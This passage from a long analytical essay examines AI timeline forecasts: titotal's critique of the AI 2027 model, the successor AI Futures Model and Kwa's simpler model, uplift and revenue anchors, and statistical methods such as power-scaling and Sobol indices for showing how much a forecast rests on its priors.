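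titotal's objections to the second method were partly about the role of RE-Bench. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which predicted that AIs would reach the best human level, a score of 1.5, in 2026. To do this, Lifland and Jurkovic had to guess the highest achievable score, and they chose 2.0, give or take 0.25. When titotal left the ceiling free, the fit put it close to the scores AIs had already reached. With a ceiling of 1.4, AIs would never reach 1.5 at all.

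The code drew the date from ranges the forecasters had chosen, not from this fit. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal first wrote that the write-up omitted these ranges, then found them in a table and withdrew the charge, but still thought readers would mistake the fitted curve for the input.

Another problem was that the method lowered the doubling time to about three months once AIs mastered RE-Bench, partly to allow for acceleration before that point. It did this even in the runs that were supposed to be exponential, so those runs included a sudden jump in pace that had no basis in the data.

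### The authors' case for acceleration

*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project's detailed reply from December 2025, accepts that the original reasons for acceleration were underdeveloped but concludes that acceleration should have been given more than 45%.

AI 2027's main argument for faster-than-exponential growth is based on an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. If its success rate stays above 80% however long the task, its 80% horizon is infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity with finite effective compute, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

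An AI could also beat people at every task length and still succeed on fewer than 80% of extremely long tasks, in which case its horizon would be finite. Lifland thinks this less likely and offers a thought experiment in which a human coder, sped up 100 times, can make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and the coder can recognise a success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. This holds only if the attempts are independent, and a coder who lacks a necessary idea may fail all 100 for the same reason.

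Their second argument is that later doublings should be easier because the skills needed for long projects carry over from one to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take new specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of the same planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. titotal doubted that this applies to AIs that learn from examples, since there are many more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones.

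Even if both arguments are right, they don't establish when growth starts to accelerate or how strongly. The forecasters acknowledge that the horizon could grow exponentially until shortly before the level of effective compute at which it becomes infinite. Lifland tried to estimate *d* by judging how hard various steps would be, without first working out what his answers implied. Comparing steps of hours with steps of weeks gave about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, those values put the bound at 64 and 15 months respectively.

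The estimates apply to different ranges, so they need not conflict. They suggest that acceleration should strengthen as horizons lengthen, which a constant *d* cannot represent. Lifland looked for a better curve of similar simplicity, did not find one, and kept the old form with a median *d* of 0.92. By the AI Futures Project's account, *d* comes mostly from the prior, because the project relies more on the conceptual arguments than on METR's data, which it considers weak evidence either for or against acceleration.

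They also responded to the nanosecond test, arguing that the doubling time is tied to a level of ability, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling enough that the curve still passes through 15 minutes at the same pace. Under that rule, starting at 15 nanoseconds would delay the forecast by about 159 years instead of eight months. This is a good answer about the starting point, because forecasters observe the horizon and its doubling time together. But it doesn't restore the influence of the required level, since the bound measured from 15 minutes is still 45 months.

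### Judgement, and what the authors changed

titotal holds that a model needs either strong conceptual grounds or a good record against data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that eleven data points cannot support six or more parameters. The authors reply that some decisions depend on a date whether or not anyone calculates it. A person choosing whether to go to law school, for example, can ignore AI, but this amounts to assuming that it will not change the profession soon. They would also adjust a simpler model by intuition for whatever it left out, so they prefer to write the adjustments down as parameters.

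Removing a parameter from a model is still a judgement about its value. A plain exponential forecast, for example, sets *d* to exactly 1, which is a prior with no width. But adding *d* to the model provides no information about its value, and using only the value 0.9 hid how much the forecast depended on *d*.

The most consequential error the authors accepted was in how the code interpolated AI's speed-up of software research, which was meant to rise from 1.1 to 8.5 in Lifland's forecast. The code interpolated geometrically between those two numbers, which gave 3.06 halfway. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives 1.87 halfway and never falls below 1 in the past. Correcting this moved the median nine months later. It also made the accelerating curve fit past horizons much better, though the authors call this largely luck because they had not checked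 the fit before publication.

They also withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration, which was that companies seemed to be releasing AIs sooner after training them, reportedly after one month for Grok 3 compared with seven for GPT-4. titotal pointed out that this shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is. If the reported figures are right, GPT-4 and Grok 3 were finished six months further apart than their release dates suggest.

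The authors had circulated a graph as the scenario's path, but it was not a run of the model, and they agreed that they should have used one or labelled the graph more clearly. The caption gave the amount by which each doubling got easier as 15%, not 10%, and because of a coding mistake the plotted curve did not follow the 15% rule either.

Lifland had revised the model in May 2025, before the critique appeared, in response to another reviewer. In the new version, drawing *d* from a distribution moved the median of the time-horizon method by one month, letting acceleration begin at longer horizons moved it by five, and a better treatment of diminishing returns to research moved it by 13. With all the corrections, including the one for the speed-up, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder went from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to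 30%.

The successor, the AI Futures Model, drops RE-Bench, which its developers agreed had served little purpose, and starts its simulation in 2012 so that users can compare it with the past. It keeps the constant doubling factor. But in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They were unsure whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, and said that disagreements about acceleration could lead to vastly different dates. They now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, for which the shape of growth matters less.

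In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later put it at about 75%. In November 2026, however, Lifland and colleagues returned their forecast to 2027, because they calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. This evidence concerns how much AI helps researchers, which the 2025 model represented separately, and it doesn't settle whether each doubling of the horizon is inherently easier than the last.

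## The AI Futures Model: 33 parameters, 8 parameters and 3

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 timelines model with the AI Futures Model, and the forecast for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later. Changes to the equations caused more of that shift than new evidence did. The new model has 33 parameters, but only some of their values come from data, and "the rest are intuitive guesses", according to the AI Futures Project.

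The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder of AI 2027.

### From effective compute to an Automated Coder

The model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires by plotting METR's time horizons against the effective compute available at each date, extending the curve to a required horizon, and taking the effective compute at that point. Because the curve is plotted against effective compute instead of time, horizons grow more slowly if companies run short of chips, and faster if AI speeds up research.

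The share of coding tasks that AIs can do then rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve has to match an estimate of today's coding uplift and reach 100% at the required effective compute. As AIs take over tasks, the engineers concentrate on the rest, so the company can run more experiments, up to the limit of its computing power. Experiments make software more efficient, which raises effective compute and automates more tasks.

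As in the AI 2027 model, each run of the simulation draws its inputs from the forecaster's ranges. The table lists the main inputs up to the Automated Coder.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Present doubling time of the horizon | METR's measurements, plus a choice of which years to count |
| Growth in compute and staff | Recent trends, then a projected slowdown |
| Required horizon at 80% success | Guessed: 3 years for Kokotajlo, 125 for Lifland |
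| Doubling factor *d* | Mostly prior |
| Present coding uplift | Judged from surveys and a few studies |
| How far extra work on automated tasks makes up for tasks AIs cannot do | Judged |
| How much a shortage of compute for experiments slows research | Judged |

The doubling factor, *d*, matters most. Thomas Kwa reports in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which METR published as a note in February 2026, that changing *d* alone can move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

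The effect of the growth assumption depends on the other settings. With Kokotajlo's settings, switching from accelerating to exponential growth delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If horizons also doubled every four months or so, as they had recently, the exponential version gave 2030. A measured input could therefore undo most of the effect of a guessed one. But Kokotajlo doubted that the recent pace would last. Companies had begun scaling up reinforcement learning in 2024, and they could not sustain that rate once it used most of their training compute. If that scale-up explains the faster growth, we can infer little about *d* from the recent pace.

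### A five-year shift, mostly without new data

The AI Futures Project compared the old and new models using Lifland's median parameters. The old time-horizon method, with accelerating growth, predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicted one in December 2031. The project breaks down the difference as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
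| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments treated as a separate input to research | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |

New measurements account for only 0.6 years of this, because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's earlier median parameters predicted.

Part of the largest change corrects a mistake about diminishing returns. The new model uses a standard equation from the economics of research:

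$$S' = R\,S^{1-\beta}$$

Here *S* is software efficiency, *S*′ is how fast it rises, *R* is research effort, and β sets how quickly further progress gets harder. Dividing both sides by *S* gives a growth rate of *R*/*S*^β, which falls as software improves unless research effort keeps rising.

Suppose effort has been growing steadily for years and AI then permanently doubles it. Software efficiency grows twice as fast at first, but this faster growth also makes further progress harder sooner, so growth returns to its old rate. Software ends up 2^(1/β) times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. At β = 0.65 that is a factor of 2.9, or about eight months' progress if efficiency grows fivefold a year. In the AI 2027 model, β was in effect zero, so the same doubling of effort would have permanently doubled the growth rate.

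Neither the old model's range of dates nor the new model's allows for errors in the equations, so Lifland adjusts the output by judgement. In December 2025, the new model with Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. Lifland moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. Lifland had made the same kind of adjustment to the AI 2027 model's output and thought the later date now looked better.

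The other main reason was data, because the model implicitly assumes that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a bit, at least where AI-generated data is a poor substitute. As with data quality in the scaling laws, the fitted trend doesn't show whether data will keep pace.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), new evidence moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR revised its tasks and measured several new AIs. He also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive.

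A plain exponential shows roughly how much each change contributed. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes would take 68 months to grow to three years at the old doubling time and 49 months at the new one. Lowering the required horizon to one year reduces that to 43 months. About three quarters of the reduction thus comes from the doubling time, which METR's data constrain. Still, Lifland's shift of about a year and a half was no larger than the adjustment Lifland had made by judgement a few months earlier.

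### Kwa's model

Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand and did not use time horizons, which he considered too poorly defined to determine *d*. It has two equations:

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + \left(E_{\text{half}}/CS\right)^{v}}$$

*L* is human labour, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AIs have automated. *CS* is effective compute, and *E*<sub>half</sub> is the effective compute at which *f* is one half. People work only on the tasks that remain, so when half the tasks are automated, each remaining task gets twice the labour. Kwa assumes that extra work on automated tasks cannot substitute for work on the rest, which makes the total speed-up 1/(1 − *f*). At 99% automation, research labour is 100 times as productive.

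The ratio of automated to unautomated tasks, *f*/(1 − *f*), is proportional to effective compute raised to the power *v*, so a higher *v* means faster automation. In the middle of Kwa's range, the ratio doubles when effective compute grows sevenfold.

Kwa draws the parameters independently from triangular distributions, whose density falls in a straight line from a peak to zero at each end. The ranges are "basically educated guesses", taken from other timeline models and from asking around. The last column of the table comes from solving the equations approximately, with every other input at the middle of its range.

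| Input | Value or range | Date of 99% automation at the low and high ends |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | Fivefold a year | – |
| Growth in compute | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then about twofold and slowing | – |
| Growth in human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then 10% a year | – |
| Share automated, January 2026 | 25–50% | 2034, 2032 |
| Slowness of automation, 1/*v* | 1.5–4.2 | Start of 2029, 2038 |
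| Difficulty of further progress, β | 0.3–1 | Early 2030, mid-2035 |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8–1 | About a year apart |
| Labour's share of those returns | 12–35% | Hardly changes |

With every parameter at its middle value, AIs start at 37.5% automation and need about two million times as much effective compute to reach 99%. At the initial rate of 13-fold growth a year, this would take 5.7 years. Software progress gets harder and compute growth slows after 2029, so the full calculation gives early 2033. Kwa's simulations have a median of late 2032 (mid-2032 in another part of the note). 1/*v* and β affect the date most in these simulations.

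The sensitivity analysis cannot show how much an input matters if that input stays fixed. Kwa calls the measurement of algorithmic progress one of the two main uncertainties but gives its present rate a single value. The estimates in the section on scaling laws ranged from 1.57-fold to 60-fold growth a year. If Kwa had used threefold growth, the same progress would have taken 7.1 years at the opening pace instead of 5.7, and with tenfold growth it would have taken 4.5.

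Drawing the parameters independently also keeps combinations that the past makes unlikely. The small amount of work that AIs had automated by the start of 2025 is useful evidence about *v*, although Kwa writes that it probably makes testing the model on earlier years infeasible. Suppose AIs had automated at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. The ratio of automated to unautomated work then rose at least 2.4-fold while effective compute rose 13-fold, which requires 1/*v* to be below 2.9. That would exclude nearly half of Kwa's range and bring the forecast forward by more than a year. Kwa has used the same argument against the latest dates in the AI Futures Model. The argument is weakened by the fact that both percentages are also estimates.

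### What the agreement between two models is worth

Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". Kwa's simpler model left out time horizons, accelerating horizon growth and the separate treatment of researchers' judgement about which experiments to run, but both models gave dates in the early 2030s. Someone who rejects those three parts of the AI Futures Model can therefore still get a similar date.

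The two models still share some assumptions. Both use the same equation for diminishing returns and an S-shaped curve for automation, and Kwa's path for compute after 2030 imitates the AI Futures Model's. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold a year from 2029, the approximate solution of Kwa's equations would give early 2035 instead of early 2033. The AI Futures Model's dates would also move later, so the two models could still agree even if both were wrong.

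Some of Kwa's changes also offset one another, so individual changes could matter even if the final date is similar. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve levels off at 105%, so AIs eventually do all the coding. Kwa's curve only approaches 100%, which makes the forecast later, but Kwa also lets compute substitute more easily for labour, which makes the forecast earlier.

### Three parameters and a new starting point

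In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. They prefer the one based on coding uplift. They had wanted to use it earlier, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that there was no good series of measurements to extend.

Since an uplift of 1 means no help, the help itself is uplift minus 1. The simplest version of the method assumes that this quantity grows exponentially:

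$$\text{months} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\frac{\text{required uplift} - 1}{\text{present uplift} - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028 when counted from August 2026. The table changes one input at a time.

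| Inputs | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 |
| Required uplift 10 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Required uplift 32 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Required uplift 100 | 6.6 | 33 |
| Present uplift 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 |
| Present uplift 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 |
| Present uplift 4 | 2.7 | 13 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| Doubling time 9 months | 4.2 | 38 |

The required level now matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by less than four months. Kokotajlo was unsure whether the required time horizon was a month or a hundred years, a difference of about ten doublings.

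Present uplift has become the more important unknown. In the table, the date moves by 31 months between an uplift of 1.04 and one of 4, and Kokotajlo considered evidence for values at both ends of this range. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which is probably an overestimate. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, of which coding is one part.

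Researchers can measure present uplift now, unlike the required level. A trial that measured uplift to within 25% would fix the starting point to within two months, but no such trial exists for the leading companies' engineers. Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository, using language models to estimate how long each change would have taken without AI. By these estimates, the work done on 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026 would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

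There is less evidence for the doubling time. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. The comparison is rough because the 1.25 was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 was a geometric mean. AI Futures Project lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the AI in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth was slower.

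In Kwa's equations, a speed-up of 1/(1 − *f*) means that the help equals *f*/(1 − *f*), which grows as a power of effective compute. At the opening pace and the middle value of *v*, the help doubles every nine months. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fastest end of Kwa's range. Kwa's definition covers all AI research and Kokotajlo's covers only coding, but the two imply very different rates of automation.

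### What uplift leaves undetermined

The full AI Futures Model uses uplift to help set its automation curve, which depends on three unknowns: how much AI helps today, how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, and how much effective compute full automation takes. Estimates of present uplift and its growth can settle two of these. The forecaster still has to assume a shape for the distribution of difficulty, including whether there is a long tail of tasks that AIs master much later than the others.

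The AI Futures Model's automation curve levels off at 105%, a value Kwa calls "somewhat arbitrary". Suppose, using Kwa's simple speed-up formula, that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 is currently doubling every five months, and that effective compute grows steadily. AIs can then do every coding task after 23 months if the curve levels off at 105%, after 34 months if it levels off at 101%, and after 16 months if it levels off at 120%. All three versions match the same present uplift and growth. The difference appears only near full automation, so data from today's engineers could not show which version is right.

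The link between uplift and the milestone is also uncertain. A reader of the AI Futures Project's update objected that speeding up human programmers, however much, does not show that AIs can work without any. The project replied that AIs are taking over the work gradually, which makes uplift a reasonable proxy for how close they are to doing all of it. The reader then suggested that managers might start giving work directly to AIs well before uplift reached 32, or might not be ready to do without their best engineers even after those engineers' uplift had passed 32.

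### Revenue and the agreement of three anchors

The third anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. Lifland and colleagues relate it to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, and extend the relationship to the revenue they expect when an Automated Coder arrives. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and in August the index was rising by 15 points a year. They expect a slowdown and use current revenue growth of five to seven times a year.

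Companies can measure revenue far more accurately than uplift, but the required revenue is a guess. At sixfold annual growth, a tenfold error in that guess moves the date by 15 months. Revenue can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. Readers pointed out that sales can grow while AI still depends on human coders, and that competition between similar products can hold prices down even as ability rises.

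With Kokotajlo's parameters, time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had guessed the parameters without working out the results in advance, and he took the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the August update acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift parameters.

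The agreement between the three estimates adds less confidence the more their errors are correlated. If the estimates have equal standard deviations, averaging them reduces the standard deviation by 42% when their errors are independent, but by only 7% when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. A high correlation is likely because one person chose all the inputs and all three anchors run through the same model of compute and research. The anchors do use different kinds of evidence, which protects the forecast against, for example, a fault in METR's tasks.

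Kokotajlo also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027; at 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. This check doesn't require a horizon, an uplift or a revenue target, but it assumes that the rest of the scenario has the right proportions.

Each forecaster weighted the anchors separately and then adjusted the result. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

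| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians span 26 months even though the forecasters share a model and most of their evidence. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Halstead had lowered this to 60%, partly to allow for unknown factors and partly because weaknesses in AIs' alignment and reasoning about evidence might limit uplift. Lifland again moved the dates later to account for unknown mistakes and data bottlenecks. Lifland's range remains especially wide. Its 10th percentile is about where it was in December 2025, although the median is two and a half years earlier.

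When a reader asked whether a year of data should narrow such a forecast, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average. The forecast could still widen if progress was slower than expected, because later dates fall in years when compute and staff are growing more slowly.

### A result the model gave less than 4%

In November 2026, METR's study of Anthropic gave the model its hardest test so far. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

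The 1.7 combines METR's measurement of a 1.9-fold acceleration with its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which gives 1.7 after rounding. If AI accounted for half, the figure would be 1.45. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR's 95% interval for the 1.9 was 1.5 to 2.8, and that other assumptions about the difficulty of test questions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. If the measured acceleration were 1.1, the AI-driven acceleration would be only 1.08, which would not have contradicted the model.

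Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated histories that matched the estimated acceleration. This filter acts as a crude likelihood that gives all other histories zero weight. In the remaining histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers, was February 2027. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 made the median later, because it ruled out many histories in which AI's contribution was growing faster.

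Filtering simulated histories works well if the true history is among them. But fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's runs reached the observed acceleration, so the new forecast comes from a small and unusual part of the prior. In the typical surviving run, AIs already matched a median human researcher at choosing experiments by September 2026. METR's acceleration estimate did not measure that ability, so its level in these runs depends on the model's equations.

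A surprising result can also mean that the model's equations are wrong. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10% chance to a different model, under which the observed acceleration had a 30% probability, compared with 4% under the original model. After seeing the acceleration, the forecaster should raise the different model's chance to 45%. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in both the parameters and the structure of their model, but could not reach strong conclusions.

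They also used several simpler methods. Linearly extrapolating recent progress in AIs' research judgement gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated parameter uncertainty. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. The methods behind the forecast of 2027 draw on overlapping evidence from Anthropic, so their errors are probably correlated.

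Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt this reading of them in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). METR concluded that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but Tadepalli argues that compute for experiments is a likely cause. The AI Futures Model could represent this, because it treats experiment compute as an input to research. However, selecting runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI assumes that METR has correctly separated the effect of AI from that of experiment compute. Tadepalli adds that evidence about automating AI research doesn't settle whether the resulting AIs would soon surpass experts in other fields, where they may need data that is slow to collect.

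Forecasters who discuss the same evidence still reach different probabilities. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on 27 November, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gave about 20%, and his median for full automation was 2040.

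## How to show what a forecast owes to its priors, and whether to publish it

When forecasters use the same model and mostly the same evidence but date a milestone years apart, the difference comes from judgement. Readers cannot tell from a published date and range how much of the forecast rests on that judgement. Statisticians have several ways to find out, and most take little extra work once the model runs on a computer.

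### Comparing each prior with its posterior

The simplest check is to draw each parameter's prior and posterior on the same chart. If the curves coincide, the forecaster learned nothing about that parameter from the data.

These charts can mislead because each shows only one parameter. Suppose *a* and *b* have independent bell-shaped priors, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the data reveal their sum exactly. Each posterior then has a standard deviation of 0.71, so both charts show a modest narrowing. The data completely determine a forecast that depends on *a* + *b*, but add nothing to one that depends on *a* − *b*, whose standard deviation is 1.41 both before and after. The charts look the same in both cases, so the forecaster should also compare the prior and posterior for the date itself.

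Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise the prior to a power and measure its influence by how far the posterior moves. A power of 2 strengthens the prior and a power of ½ weakens it. Raising the likelihood to a power simulates having more or less data. In their example, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.5, and the estimate from the data is 5 with a standard error of 1. The posterior mean is 4.3, falling to 3.8 with the stronger prior and rising to 4.6 with the weaker one.

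By contrast, strengthening the data has no effect on the required level in a timeline, because its likelihood is flat and a flat function raised to any power is still flat. Weakening the prior by raising it to the power ½ widens the level's standard deviation from 4 doublings to 5.7, or from 17 months to 24 at the current pace. When a parameter responds to the prior but not to the likelihood, the data contain no information about it.

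Power-scaling a bell-shaped prior changes its width but not its centre, and forecasters disagree mostly about the centre. Power-scaling has no effect on a flat prior. Kallioinen and colleagues caution that the absence of a warning does not prove the posterior is insensitive to the prior, and they tell analysts not to keep adjusting their priors until the warnings stop.

### Changing one input, and changing all of them

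Many modellers vary one input at a time and hold the others at their central values. The result is easy to interpret, because any change in the output must come from the input they moved. But *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) shows how few combinations of inputs this method explores. With ten inputs, the possible combinations form a ten-dimensional cube, and every point the test visits lies within the largest sphere that fits inside it. That sphere fills only 0.25% of the cube. With 33 inputs, as in the AI Futures Model, the share is about two parts in 10¹⁶.

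The unexplored corners matter only if inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Inputs do interact in timeline models. The table shows the months until a milestone if the first doubling takes 4.3 months.

| Doubling factor *d* | 10 doublings needed | 18 doublings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28 | 37 |
| 1 | 43 | 77 |

Two forecasters can both do the test correctly and get different results, because the required level moves the date by nine months when the starting value of *d* is 0.9 and by 34 months when it is 1.

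Sobol indices avoid this problem by letting all the inputs vary together and dividing the variance of the output among them. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) explains the method. If the four cases in the table are equally likely, the mean wait is 46 months and the variance is 352. Averaging over *d* gives 36 months for the lower required level and 57 for the higher one. The variance of those two averages is 115, so the required level has a main index of 115/352, or 33%. This is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the required level. The same calculation gives 55% for *d*. The remaining 12% comes from the interaction between *d* and the required level.

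An input's total index is its main index plus every interaction that involves it. Here the totals are 45% for the required level and 67% for *d*. They add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

An index shows how much an input matters, but not whether any evidence supports the range the forecaster gave it. In the 14-doubling illustration, the required level had a main index of about 92% although no data supported its range, and a measured input could have the same index. The forecaster therefore has to list the source of each range beside its index. An input fixed at a single value gets an index of zero, however uncertain its true value is. This would happen to the present rate of algorithmic progress in Kwa's model.

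Francom and Nachtsheim note that Sobol indices summarise uncertainty by variance alone. This is a particular weakness for timelines, because a few runs that reach the milestone in 2300 can dominate the variance, and runs that never reach it have no date to include. Calculating the indices for the chance of arrival by a given year avoids both problems.

### Rival priors and held-out years

Sobol indices divide up the spread of a forecast, but they do not show how the forecast would change if the forecaster's central guesses were wrong. To find out, the forecaster can rerun or refit the model with the priors of someone who disagrees. In December 2025, for example, Kokotajlo's required horizon was three work-years and Lifland's was 125. The difference is 5.4 doublings, which changes the forecast date by only 23 months if each doubling takes a constant 4.3 months.

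This check covers only the priors somebody thinks to try. Colleagues who read the same papers and talk every week may share a mistake, and replacing one colleague's priors with another's will not reveal it.

Testing on held-out years can show that a forecast is wrong, not just that it depends on a prior. The forecaster hides the last year or two of data, fits the model to the rest, and compares its predictions with what happened. But this only tests the forecast as far ahead as the hidden years extend. Suppose a straight line has the right slope at the end of the fitted data but misses the slight bend from the earlier example. Its predicted horizon is wrong by 17% after one year, well within the error of a single measurement, but by a factor of 45 after five years.

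The forecaster usually also knows what happened in the held-out years, and may have unintentionally chosen a curve that fits those years. Forecasts written down in advance avoid this problem, but they take years to accumulate. Held-out years also cannot test the required level.

### Independence is itself a prior

Most simulations draw each input separately, which assumes that learning the value of one input would not change the forecaster's estimates of the others.

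Suppose a forecast multiplies eight factors, each uncertain by one doubling, so that on a scale of doublings it adds eight numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the sum is

$$8 + 8 \times 7 \times \rho$$

where ρ is the correlation between each pair. If the factors are independent, the variance is 8 and the standard deviation is 2.8. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 24.8 and the standard deviation is 5.0. The typical error in the product grows from a factor of 7 to a factor of about 32, although the forecaster's belief about each factor is the same as before.

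A correlation of 0.3 is plausible when one person sets all eight ranges, since someone who is too optimistic about one input is likely to be too optimistic about others. Correlations can also be negative, and a correlation of −0.1 between every pair would reduce the standard deviation to 1.5. Two effects in the AI 2027 model were probably negatively correlated. Time horizons had recently grown faster, which could mean that each doubling was inherently easier than the last or that AI was already speeding up research. If one effect explains more of the faster growth, the other explains less, so a simulation that draws them independently can count the same evidence twice.

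Correlation also makes Sobol indices misleading. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) gives an example with two equally important inputs. Each has a total index of 0.5 if they are independent, but 0 if they are perfectly correlated, because the total index measures the variance that remains when every other input is known, and knowing one input reveals the other. Shapley effects, which come from game theory, handle this case better. The analyst adds the inputs in every possible order, records how much more variance each one explains when added, and averages the results. Whichever of the two correlated inputs is added first explains all the variance, so each gets 0.5.

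Shapley effects still require the forecaster to state the correlations. Koch (2025), in *Covering Unknown Correlations in Bayesian Priors by Inflating Uncertainties*, gives a method for cases where they are unknown. The paper deals with combined analyses of physics experiments that use different nuisance parameters to describe overlapping effects. The analyst sorts the parameters into blocks within which the correlations are known, treats the blocks as independent, and multiplies all the prior variances by the number of blocks. If each of the eight factors is its own block, the variance rises from 8 to 64 and the standard deviation to 8, the same as under perfect correlation. This ensures that the result is not too narrow, whatever the correlations are, though it can be much too wide.

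This guarantee holds only if the answer depends roughly linearly on the parameters over the range of their uncertainty. Koch also advises against the method when the parameters are the main source of uncertainty in the answer. Timelines fail both conditions, because the date depends on *d* in a strongly nonlinear way and the required level is the main source of uncertainty. If *d* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, 14 doublings take 77 months on average. Doubling the variance of *d*, as Koch's rule requires with two blocks, raises the average to 95 months, so an adjustment meant only to widen the forecast would also move its average date a year and a half later. For such cases Koch recommends working out how the parameters are actually related, which for a timeline requires more judgement.

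### A term for what the model leaves out

All of these checks except the held-out years take the equations as given. To allow for wrong equations, statisticians add a discrepancy term:

observation = model output + δ(*x*) + measurement error

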